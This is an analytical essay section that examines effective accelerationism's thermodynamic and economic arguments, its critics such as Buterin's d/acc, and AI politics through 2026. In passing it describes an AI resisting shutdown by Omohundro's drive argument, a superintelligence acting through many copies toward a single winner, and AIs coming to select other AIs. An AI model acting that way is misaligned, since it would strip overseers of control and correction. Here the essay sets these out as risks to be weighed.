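Beff Jezos and Bayeslord begin their notes by attributing the origin of life to "dissipative adaptation". In the physicist Jeremy England's theory of this process, matter with a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy.

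On this account, living things are likely because they are good at using up energy. Verdon points out that a person gives off far more heat than a rock of similar mass. Two people give off more than one, so the universe also favors copying, and therefore evolution. Intelligence helps living things find food and fuel. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism directs resources to the most useful of these organisms, which makes it a form of intelligence too. A civilization spread across the stars would use the most energy, so Verdon and Bayeslord want people to help create one.

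The argument relies on the word "favors", which can mean that something is physically possible, likely or good. England's best-known result is about what is physically possible.

### England's bound

Broken eggs don't reassemble themselves, so anyone can tell when a film of an egg breaking is running backward. More precisely, a process that produces $\sigma$ units of entropy is about $e^{\sigma}$ times as likely as its exact reverse. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, used this to calculate the minimum heat that something must give off when it copies itself.

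Suppose that each copy makes another at a rate $g$ and falls apart into its raw materials at a rate $\delta$. England treated falling apart as the reverse of copying. If growth is much faster than decay, copying is hard to reverse, so it must produce a lot of entropy:

$$\ln\frac{g}{\delta} \le \Delta s_{\text{total}}$$

Here $\Delta s_{\text{total}}$ is the total entropy that one replication produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A replicator that produces 4.6 units can grow at most about 100 times ($e^{4.6}$) as fast as it decays. If its copies last 100 days on average, each can make at most about one new copy a day.

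A molecule that copies itself every hour and lasts four years has a ratio of about 35,000, so it needs at least 10.5 units. If it lasted a thousand times longer, it would need at least 17.4. The minimum for copying at a given speed is therefore higher for more durable things. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reports that this may have given RNA an advantage over DNA before life began, because RNA can grow faster.

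The bound sets only a maximum. A replicator that produces 4.6 units might grow 100 times as fast as it decays, or twice as fast, or not at all. It might also waste the extra energy. *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that real organisms seem to do best at intermediate rates. The inequality doesn't imply that a replicator will reach its maximum, or that anyone has a reason to help it do so.

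The bound may not apply to real replicators. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that nothing can both grow and decay in the way England's formula requires without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. When a molecule copies itself, one copy and some raw material become two copies. The reverse reaction starts with two copies, so its rate depends on how often pairs meet, whereas England assumed that each copy decays independently. Ordinary death isn't the reverse of copying either, because it doesn't turn a bacterium back into the nutrients it consumed.

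### Does the universe favor using energy?

Verdon and Bayeslord need a stronger claim than England's bound, that futures which use more energy are more likely than futures which use less. They attribute this claim to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates three separate results. These results don't support the claim in general. Crooks's theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not with alternative processes. For example, a log gives off its heat much faster when it burns than when it rots. Neither process ever runs backward, but we can't infer from this whether a particular log will burn or rot. That depends on whether the wood is dry and whether someone lights it.

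England's work on dissipative adaptation does compare alternatives. It shows that, other things being equal, matter is more likely to end up in states it reaches by absorbing and giving off a lot of energy. In real systems, other things, such as the energy of the states themselves, often aren't equal. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the concept "somewhat controversial" because the equations are hard to link clearly to physical systems.

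Verdon can point out that life has spread over nearly the whole Earth and now launches rockets. This is better evidence than the theorem, but it comes from one planet. Venus and Mars have had sunlight for as long, and nobody has found life on either. Even on Earth, nearly every species that ever lived has died out, including many that were good at finding energy.

As Truthdig points out, England doesn't extend his theory to companies or capitalism. Verdon added that step, but a successful company needn't use more energy than its rivals. A company that makes efficient light bulbs, for example, grows by helping its customers use less energy.

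### The Kardashev scale

E/acc measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilizations by their energy use. A Type I civilization uses roughly the energy available on its planet, Type II that of its star and Type III that of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later turned the scale into a formula, in which $P$ is power in watts:

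$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.3, so $K$ is about 0.73. Type I is $10^{16}$ watts, or 500 times as much. If energy use grew by 3 percent a year, it would take

$$\frac{\ln 500}{\ln 1.03} \approx 210 \text{ years}$$

to get there. Verdon defines Type I as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is about 17 times more than Sagan's figure and would take roughly another century.

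Waste heat would become a problem on the way. If people produced $10^{16}$ watts on Earth from nuclear power, the heat would equal about 8 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs and would warm it by around 5 degrees Celsius. Supporters could answer that heavy industry would move into space by then, as the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos hopes. But distance would limit growth in space too. At 3 percent a year, humanity would reach Type III in less than 1,800 years. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could reach most of its stars in that time, and exponential growth would have to slow long before Type III.

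Using more energy often makes people better off. Refrigerators, hospitals and desalination plants all need it, and very poor countries use very little. But the connection weakens as countries get richer. Americans use about twice as much energy per person as Germans but don't live as long. A civilization also gets the same score on the Kardashev scale whether it uses its power to run hospitals or to heat empty desert.

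Verdon and Bayeslord seem to notice the difference. They first say that the universe favors turning free energy into entropy, and later that civilization should turn free energy into "utility". Most people would agree with that aim, but it doesn't follow from the claim about the universe.

### From "is" to "ought"

Verdon and Bayeslord say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which they mean the tendency of physics to produce an ever-growing civilization. Even if physics did make such a civilization likely, that alone would not be a reason to pursue it. A reader's comment under the notes gives the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because it is the will of the universe that her body should return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil.

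Verdon gives a more practical version of the reply that it is pointless to fight the universe. He says that people can either join the acceleration or "get left behind". If growth is coming anyway, it is sensible to prepare for it, but preparing for it is different from hastening it. Preparing can also mean guarding against a force, as engineers do when they put railings on balconies to stop people from falling.

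He also worries that pessimism about the future helps make itself true, and calls it "hyperstitious", adapting a term from the CCRU. He wants to spread optimism for the same reason. But if pessimism on Twitter can change the future of civilization, then growth depends on what people decide, and they need a reason to choose it.

Verdon gave Fridman such a reason when he said that the process which produced us "is good and we should keep it going", and that because life and consciousness are precious, we have a responsibility to spread them. This avoids the leap from fact to value by starting with a value. It is also the best version of e/acc, since many people would agree that life is precious. But someone who agrees could want life to spread to the stars and still think that building a superintelligence quickly is too dangerous. Physics can't settle that dispute, so e/acc needs its other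 arguments to show that going fast is safe.

### Will markets make AI safe?

Verdon thinks safety matters, and he expects customers to demand it. He argues that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so companies won't buy one that is unreliable or doesn't do what they want. In his view, AIs that serve people well will attract more money and users, and the others will disappear. He compares this to the way people turned wolves into dogs.

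He and Bayeslord also appeal to a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. In a market split evenly between companies that stay the same size and companies that grow by 20 percent a year, average growth is 10 percent. After a year, the growing companies make up 54.5 percent of the market, so average growth rises to 10.9 percent. If instead half the market shrinks by 20 percent a year and the other half grows by 40 percent, average growth also starts at 10 percent but rises to 18.2 percent after a year. Verdon concludes that people who want progress should "embrace variance", and that regulation slows progress by making everyone alike.

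Fitness in this theorem means only success at growing or reproducing. A casino that finds better ways to keep addicts playing also gets fitter. The theorem also assumes that the population survives its failures. Verdon praises the American response to COVID-19 because the states tried different policies and could learn from one another, whereas China had a single policy. The American approach worked because no state's mistake could kill everyone in the other states. If a hundred laboratories each ran an experiment with a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them destroyed it.

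Liability has a similar gap. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells an AI that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year. It has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Verdon expects independent auditors to appear because customers will want proof that a product is reliable. Auditors may well appear, but customers care mostly about harm to themselves. A law could make AI companies insure against harm to others, though e/acc tends to oppose such regulation.

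Fridman also raised the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favor AIs over humans. Verdon answered that people do the selecting, because an AI runs only when someone finds it useful, and that humans working with AI may be better than AI alone. This is a good reply as long as humans are the customers. If AIs come to run most companies and choose which other AIs to use, they will do much of the selecting. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, another *LessWrong* post, thinks the whole dispute between e/acc and its critics depends on whether markets naturally make AI serve people.

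### Many AIs or one

The founders wanted as many people as possible to have powerful AI. In the 2023 discussion, Bayeslord argued that it is dangerous for a few systems to be far more capable than the world around them, because criminals can then gain a lot by building or stealing one. If everyone has similar AI, hospitals and power companies can use it to improve their defenses as attacks improve. Verdon favored open-source AI for the same reason.

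He drew another argument from his work on quantum computers, which protect information by spreading it over many parts so that a fault in one doesn't destroy it. He thought power over AI should be spread out in the same way. In November 2023 a few members of OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and nearly brought the company down. He took this as a warning against leaving so much power to a few people.

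This is a strong argument against trusting any one company or government. Truthdig compares it to the gun lobby's claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. The comparison is fair where attack is easier than defense. A defender with an equally good AI can fix a software flaw in hours, but can't vaccinate eight billion people against a new virus that quickly. Spreading AI widely is therefore a safer response to some dangers than to others.

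Verdon's plan also requires that no AI gets too far ahead. He told Fridman that he doesn't believe in a fast takeoff and expects "one big exponential", in which ability doubles at regular intervals rather than the ever-shorter ones Yudkowsky described in 1996. Steady doubling would give rivals more time to catch up. But if two AIs both double in ability every year and one has a two-year head start, the leader remains four times as capable.

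In a July 2026 exchange, an OpenAI researcher known as roon made a more basic objection, that physics does not rule out one winner. Verdon's thermodynamics applies equally to one civilization that uses $10^{16}$ watts and to ten thousand competing ones that use $10^{12}$ each, because the total power and the heat are the same. If the universe favors energy use, it might even favor a single winner that uses no resources to fight rivals.

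E/acc's best answer is about how large systems are organized, not thermodynamics. Verdon told Fridman that one central mind has never been the best way to run anything large. If 10,000 employees all reported directly to the chief executive, even an AI in that job would struggle to absorb the information and send back good instructions. Companies and organisms let each part handle its own problems. Economists have long made the same argument against central planning.

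But one winner needn't make every decision centrally. Large companies already let thousands of managers act on their own while the profits go to the same owners. A superintelligence could do this more easily by running a million copies of itself, all with the same goals, and letting each deal with local problems. Verdon's argument suggests that a single planner is unlikely to control every detail, but it doesn't show that there will be more than one owner.

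### Regulation and concentrated power

The founders feared that governments and large AI companies would form a cartel. Verdon told Fridman that one of the biggest existential risks is a future in which only they have advanced AI. He thought that large companies help write rules that then keep out competitors. A company with sales of $10 billion can easily afford a $10 million license, but three people in a basement can't. In the 2023 discussion, Marc Andreessen said this had already happened with Europe's privacy law, which he thought had strengthened the large companies it was supposed to restrain.

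Verdon also argued that safety has no natural stopping point, because a system that is 99.99 percent safe could always be 99.999 percent safe, and someone can always propose more surveillance to get there. Bayeslord's example was "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper in which Nick Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance of everyone and a very effective world government might be necessary if new technology lets small groups destroy civilization. Bostrom's suggestion was conditional, but a reader could reasonably worry that officials would adopt the surveillance without first establishing that the world is that fragile.

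Power can concentrate without regulation too. Verdon himself complained that nearly all advanced AI depends on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, using machines that ASML builds. These companies became near-monopolies because their work is very hard and expensive and the market rewarded whoever did it best, not because governments regulated AI. Verdon's remedy was to invent different hardware, which his company, Extropic, is trying to do.

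Some rules can spare small companies, for example by applying only to AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. E/acc supporters reply that governments tend to lower such limits over time. That is a reason to watch the limits, but it applies to some rules more than others. When Fridman listed four proposals from AI researchers, Verdon objected to making companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. But he had already said companies should be liable for what their AI does, and liability works only if courts enforce it.

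### The risk of extinction

Truthdig quotes Verdon as saying that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability". He told Fridman that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures, because ancestors who worried about lions lived longer. He asks people who predict doom to describe each step leading to it and give its probability, and he usually finds a step that is physically impossible or very unlikely.

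This test is useful because a disaster that needs five steps, each with a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, has only about a 3 percent chance of happening. But there may be many paths to disaster. If there were twenty independent paths with a 3 percent chance each, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 46 percent. So Verdon would have to find the weak step in nearly all the paths, including ones nobody has thought of.

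He also told Fridman, "I don't have a p(doom)", meaning an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He argued that the world is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow until nobody can calculate the odds of distant events. If he is right, he can't know that the odds of this are near zero, or that civilization will probably grow, though he says the laws of physics make growth likely. He might answer that physics allows broad predictions even when the details are unpredictable, as with the climate and the weather. But his critics also make a broad prediction, that a mind much smarter than ours, with different goals, would probably get its way.

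Supporters also argue that AI could cure diseases and end poverty, so delaying it would mean more deaths. This argument doesn't require the risk to be quite so low. About 60 million people die each year. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, or about sixteen months' worth of deaths. By this count, an extra 1 percent risk would be worth taking if hurrying meant that an AI able to prevent nearly all deaths arrived two years sooner. For an extra 10 percent risk, it would have to arrive more than thirteen years sooner. The calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, as does Bostrom's recent paper on timing.

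### Machine successors

In the notes, Verdon and Bayeslord treat the human form as only one stage in the history of intelligence. They argue that we wouldn't exist if every species among our ancestors had feared its successors. They compare people who want intelligence to remain human to people who once thought the Earth was the center of the universe. They also say that intelligence will have to move into machines to reach the stars, which is plausible, since machines don't need air and can survive a thousand-year journey.

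Verdon told Fridman that humans will most likely extend themselves with AI and live alongside non-biological AIs. He doesn't say that he wants people to die. The *LessWrong* commenter who stressed the role of markets defends him on this point, calling it a smear to say that anyone who accepts machine minds must be happy for them to kill people.

The comparison with our ancestors is less reassuring than it sounds, because those species are extinct. We are glad that they had descendants, but they got nothing from it. The Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years of our own species' arrival in Europe. Like Moravec's robots, AIs might also inherit our knowledge but none of our values.

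Verdon and Bayeslord answer part of this worry by saying that "zombies", machines that are intelligent but not conscious, would lose out to conscious ones, but they offer no evidence. Chess programs, which few people think are conscious, have beaten the best human players for years. One reader of Beff Jezos's newsletter remarked that a claim isn't true just because it fits someone's philosophy. If Verdon and Bayeslord are wrong, the competition they want to speed up could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, which would be a failure by their own standard.

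Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) complains that many people who call themselves e/acc don't take AGI seriously and use the label to signal optimism, support for the technology industry and dislike of effective altruists. It argues that anyone who does take AGI seriously has to face the possibility that it will replace us. Land was more candid about this possibility than most people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles.

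### Andreessen's manifesto

In the 2023 discussion, Andreessen wasn't sure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist, but he called himself an "un-ironic" one. He said other accelerationists wanted to break things, whereas he thought the world had been stagnating since the 1970s and needed more growth. Verdon replied that he had "nailed it."

Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. He argues that economies can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving technology. Since rich countries are having fewer children and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He agrees with Hayek that no planner knows enough, so he thinks markets are the best way to develop technology. He wants AI to advance as fast as possible and considers it a kind of murder to prevent an AI that would have saved lives.

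Much of this resembles e/acc. Andreessen describes the market as a form of intelligence and calls for deliberately accelerating technology. He proposes raising everyone's energy use to the American level, about 10 kilowatts per person, and then multiplying it by a thousand. For eight billion people, this comes to $8 \times 10^{16}$ watts, or about 1.09 on the Kardashev scale. He also looks forward to 50 billion people and the settlement of other planets.

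Andreessen lists "patron saints" in place of footnotes. They include Beff Jezos, Bayeslord, Nick Land, Friedrich Nietzsche, Hayek and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Marinetti founded Italian Futurism and later supported Mussolini, and one passage of Andreessen's text adapts Marinetti's manifesto. Andreessen also names enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people, including sustainability, tech ethics, the precautionary principle and existential risk.

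Mother Jones quotes his claim that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". He bases it on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. Verdon had gone further and called charity a waste because it doesn't sustain itself and grow as a company does. Nordhaus's figure is a good answer to people who think inventors get rich at everyone else's expense, but it is an average over the whole economy, and some inventions do more harm than good. Leaded gasoline, for example, made cars run better but damaged children's brains for decades.

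Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" over the technology industry's old impulses. Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, so he stands to profit if governments don't regulate them. This is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false. He had also been arguing for faster technological progress for years.

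Andreessen differs from the founders of e/acc mainly in wanting machines to serve people. He names Land as a patron saint and borrows his phrase "techno-capital machine", but contradicts Land's main conclusion by insisting that the machine works for people and that they will always be the masters of technology.

The manifesto doesn't explain why people would stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves. Andreessen had addressed this in an essay that June, arguing that AI is only mathematics and code that people own and control. It isn't alive, he wrote, so it has no more reason to kill us than a toaster does. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win. An AI could likewise resist being switched off, by Omohundro's argument about AI drives, because staying on would help it achieve its goal.

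## Effective accelerationism in politics, 2023–2026

### The OpenAI dispute and Verdon's name

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, described the dispute as a fight between effective altruists and e/acc.

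E/acc had little to do with the dispute over Sam Altman's removal as head of OpenAI. Employees had their own reasons to want him back, including a pending sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had stopped trusting what Altman told it. But the dispute gave e/acc a useful story, in which cautious people had nearly wrecked the world's best-known AI company.

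Two weeks later, Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. The magazine had matched details that Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon. A forensic expert compared recordings and calculated that the voice was almost three million times more likely to be Verdon's than anyone else's. Verdon confirmed in an interview that he was Jezos. Forbes argued that his growing influence gave the public an interest in knowing who he was. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology newsletter, accused the magazine of exposing him against his wishes and said he had given the interview "under extreme emotional duress".

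The article also reported that Verdon had founded an AI hardware company, Extropic, in 2022, so he stood to profit from the growth he recommended. The article did not obviously harm the movement. Andreessen and Garry Tan, another prominent investor, had already put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. That December, Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned a defense conference against what she called "effective acceleration". She said that moving fast and breaking things was too dangerous with AI.

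### Buterin's alternative

Between the two events, on November 27, Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, published *My techno-optimism* (2023). He illustrated the debate with three pictures of a person on a path. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin saw danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad.

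Vitalik Buterin agreed with e/acc that delay does great harm, and pointed out that life expectancy rose greatly over the twentieth century despite two world wars. But he didn't think profit-seeking companies would find the good paths by themselves. He wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up, and he favored those that make defense easier than attack. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

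Buterin's model was Switzerland. Its mountains make it hard to invade, so its small communities could govern themselves without a powerful ruler to protect them. He hoped technology could give everyone the same kind of protection.

| Area | Threat | Defensive technology |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Pandemics | Cleaner indoor air, early detection, vaccines that local clinics can make |
| Computers | Hacking | Secure chips in phones, proofs of citizenship that don't reveal a person's name |
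| Information | Lies and scams | Corrections that appear only if people on opposing sides approve them |
| Infrastructure | War and disaster | Satellite internet, local supplies of food and power |

In *d/acc* (2025), a sequel, Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends without lockdowns. Air filters have already slowed the virus. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket device detects it and stay home if they test positive, which is enough to stop the spread. To see how this could work, suppose that each infected person would otherwise infect three others and that filters cut this to 1.5. If 60 percent of people take precautions that prevent 60 percent of the infections they would have passed on, each case leads on average to

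$$1.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.6) = 0.96$$

new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. Filters alone would leave the number at 1.5 and precautions alone at 1.92, and the outbreak would grow in either case.

Buterin took the central idea from effective altruists, who call it differential technology development. It also resembles the "selective support" that Yudkowsky recommended in 2001. Buterin thanked several people for comments on the 2023 essay, including Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, interviewed Buterin at length and told listeners about a program for people who wanted to start defensive technology companies.

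### Can anyone steer acceleration?

Buterin presented d/acc as a more selective form of e/acc, but some accelerationists adopted the name without being selective. In 2025, he noted that a few people who called themselves d/acc described their focus as "OFFENSE".

Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a podcast run by Andreessen's firm. The summary of a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* lists whether anyone can steer acceleration among the main questions. Verdon's earlier claim that the world is too chaotic to predict suggests an objection to d/acc. If he is right, nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will help defenders. For example, a program that finds flaws in software is equally useful to hackers and to the company they are attacking.

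Buterin admits that some cases are unclear, but says the same is true of freedom, which people still find worth defending. This is a good answer for air filters, which are hard to use as weapons, but a weaker one for AI, which can help with almost anything.

He has a better argument against e/acc's hope that many competing AIs will keep one another in check. More than 70 percent of the Ethereum network once relied on a single program, so one bug could have disrupted most of it. That share fell below 45 percent only because people campaigned to reduce it. If competition among AIs works the same way, someone will have to maintain the balance that Verdon expects markets to provide.

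Buterin also asked people whether they would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year lead or delay it by ten years for everyone. He ran nine versions of this poll online, and a majority chose delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The samples were small, and his followers probably distrust central power more than most people do, but they chose delay even though they were mostly technology enthusiasts.

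### Buterin's pause button

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most convincing came from people in AI safety. They argued that superintelligence might be only about six years away, which would leave too little time to build defenses. He therefore considered how to slow AI down in his 2025 sequel.

Buterin's first suggestion was to make people legally liable for the harm that AI does. Verdon supports liability for whoever deploys an AI, but Buterin would extend it to the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI takes over. A hospital would then have another reason to secure its computers. Such a rule could punish victims, although many countries already hold gun owners responsible if they leave a weapon where a child can find it.

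If liability wasn't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that lets them run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so no government could exempt its own military. If computing power were doubling every year, a 90 percent cut would undo about three years of growth, and a 99 percent cut nearly seven.

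Since all three bodies would have to sign, any one of them could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing. This would give each body a great deal of power, although the philosophy opposes central control. Buterin sees both measures as temporary because he expects that within five years a laptop will be able to do what now takes a supercomputer.

Buterin has since gone back to stressing shared defenses. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) is about "sanctuary technology", which protects people and helps them cooperate without taking away their freedom. In December 2026 he argued with Scott Alexander about "Plan C", under which AI companies that care about safety would get ahead of less trusted ones and then press for a worldwide halt. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he fears that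 such a race would make even careful companies distrust one another. He would rather give more people access to open AI models and strengthen everyone's defenses.

### E/acc and the Trump administration

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz backed Donald Trump in July 2024. According to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), they said they would support any candidate who backed their "little tech" agenda for start-ups. After Trump won, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, explicitly linked the result to effective accelerationism. Krishnan became a White House adviser on AI, and the investor David Sacks became the administration's "AI czar". These appointments gave people with ties to e/acc's best-known supporter access to the president, but they don't prove that those people changed his policies.

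On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies training the most powerful AI models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. E/acc supporters had wanted this, but Trump had promised it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months before Andreessen endorsed him. He said he was worried that the government would use AI to censor Americans, which was not one of Verdon's main arguments.

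The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is closer to e/acc. Its more than 90 measures include faster permits for data centers and power lines, and support for open models, which Verdon and Andreessen had been defending since 2023. Krishnan helped prepare it, so both the ideas and the people overlap. But the plan's title is *Winning the Race*, and its stated goal is American dominance, whereas Verdon wanted civilization as a whole to grow. The plan also includes stricter controls on chip exports, tests for whether AI could help make weapons, and screening of people who order synthetic DNA, a measure closer to Buterin's program than to Verdon's.

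Republicans also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Supporters argued that small companies can't cope with fifty different sets of rules, much as Andreessen had said that regulation protects large companies. But businesses made this argument long before e/acc. Verdon's praise for the states' varied responses to COVID-19 counts against the policy, because a single national rule would stop them from trying different approaches to AI.

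The strongest connection is financial. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill. It wants light national rules instead of state ones, and it doesn't campaign under the e/acc name. It combines money from Andreessen, an e/acc supporter, with money from Brockman, a senior executive at one of the large AI companies that Verdon feared would write the rules with the government.

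### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to remove some of their safeguards. Anthropic refused. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by calling the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could stop military contractors from working with it. In August a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes the decision.

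Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026) notes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious.

The administration rejected the idea at once. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, "The robots will not be taking over," and called the whole thing a hoax. The Pentagon's technology office posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner (2026) quotes both remarks in the Axios article *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, along with Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, describes the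 Pentagon post as part of a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The officials' hostility to effective altruists seems to closely resemble that of e/acc, whose founders had bonded in 2022 by mocking the same people. But the officials had other reasons. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, point to fears of losing ground to China and of a slowdown bringing down the stock market, which AI companies had been holding up. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left, which made the movement an easy target for a Republican administration. The Pentagon was also in a dispute with Anthropic, some of whose early staff and funders had ties to EA.

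E/acc may have made "effective altruist" a familiar insult in the technology industry, but there is no direct evidence that the Pentagon borrowed it from there. The officials also appealed to the nation, not to the growth of intelligence. Buterin anticipated this difference in 2023, when he asked whether being e/acc required being an "America maximalist" who trusts the United States to use powerful technology well, now and in the future. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American leadership in technology as a matter of national security lets the administration call any slowdown dangerous. The administration's case for speed, unlike e/acc's, would be much weaker if China agreed to slow down too.

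### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

On September 29, two weeks after calling fears of AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading technology companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the accord is not specifically about minds that surpass humans. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

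The auditors are arriving under an agreement with the government, whereas Verdon had expected customers to demand them. No law enforces the agreement, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and the president's anger, but not a fine.

On November 30 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic is carrying on with smaller experiments, and a delay at one company doesn't stop the others. A law could bind them all, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in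 *AI #197* that Amodei's essay also lists five things AI legislation should include.

The public is much less enthusiastic about fast AI development than the government is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported that 64 percent of American adults held that view in October, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity. The administration's attacks on effective altruism don't seem to have eased these concerns.

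### Did e/acc win?

By 2026 far fewer people were using the e/acc label than two years earlier. One explanation is that the movement faded because it had won. Putting "e/acc" in a Twitter profile had been a small act of rebellion while Biden's officials were warning against it, and stopped being one once the president agreed. Some of the movement's assumptions had also become common. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complains that SpaceX sold shares to the public that June partly on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI. She traces this to a once-fringe belief that building AGI as quickly as possible is a moral duty.

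But if this was a victory for e/acc, it was limited to the movement's views on pace and came with a defeat for its views on power. Its founders had warned against a cartel of governments and large AI companies. By the end of 2026, six large companies were working out safety standards with the White House, and the Pentagon had tried to blacklist a company that refused its demands. Techdirt had already concluded in June that Trump was turning on the AI industry and that Andreessen and Horowitz had really wanted access and power.

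The other explanation is that events have turned against e/acc. The heads of several leading AI companies now say that development should slow down, voters of both parties agree, and outside auditors are coming. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Trump’s Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn’t Even Good for AI* that the administration's permissiveness hurts the companies too. If they come to believe this, they may ask for regulation themselves. But so far, supporters of a slowdown have won mainly promises. Trump has rejected an international slowdown, the accord has no legal force, and the one delay a company has announced will barely affect when dangerous AI arrives.

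The two explanations are compatible, because the first is mostly about federal policy since January 2025 and the second mostly about public opinion and the companies since the fall of 2026. Neither shows that e/acc caused the policies its supporters liked. An administration worried about China and dependent on a stock market full of AI companies would have had good reasons to favor fast AI development even if e/acc had never existed.

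## Whether early Yudkowsky and effective accelerationism share a lineage

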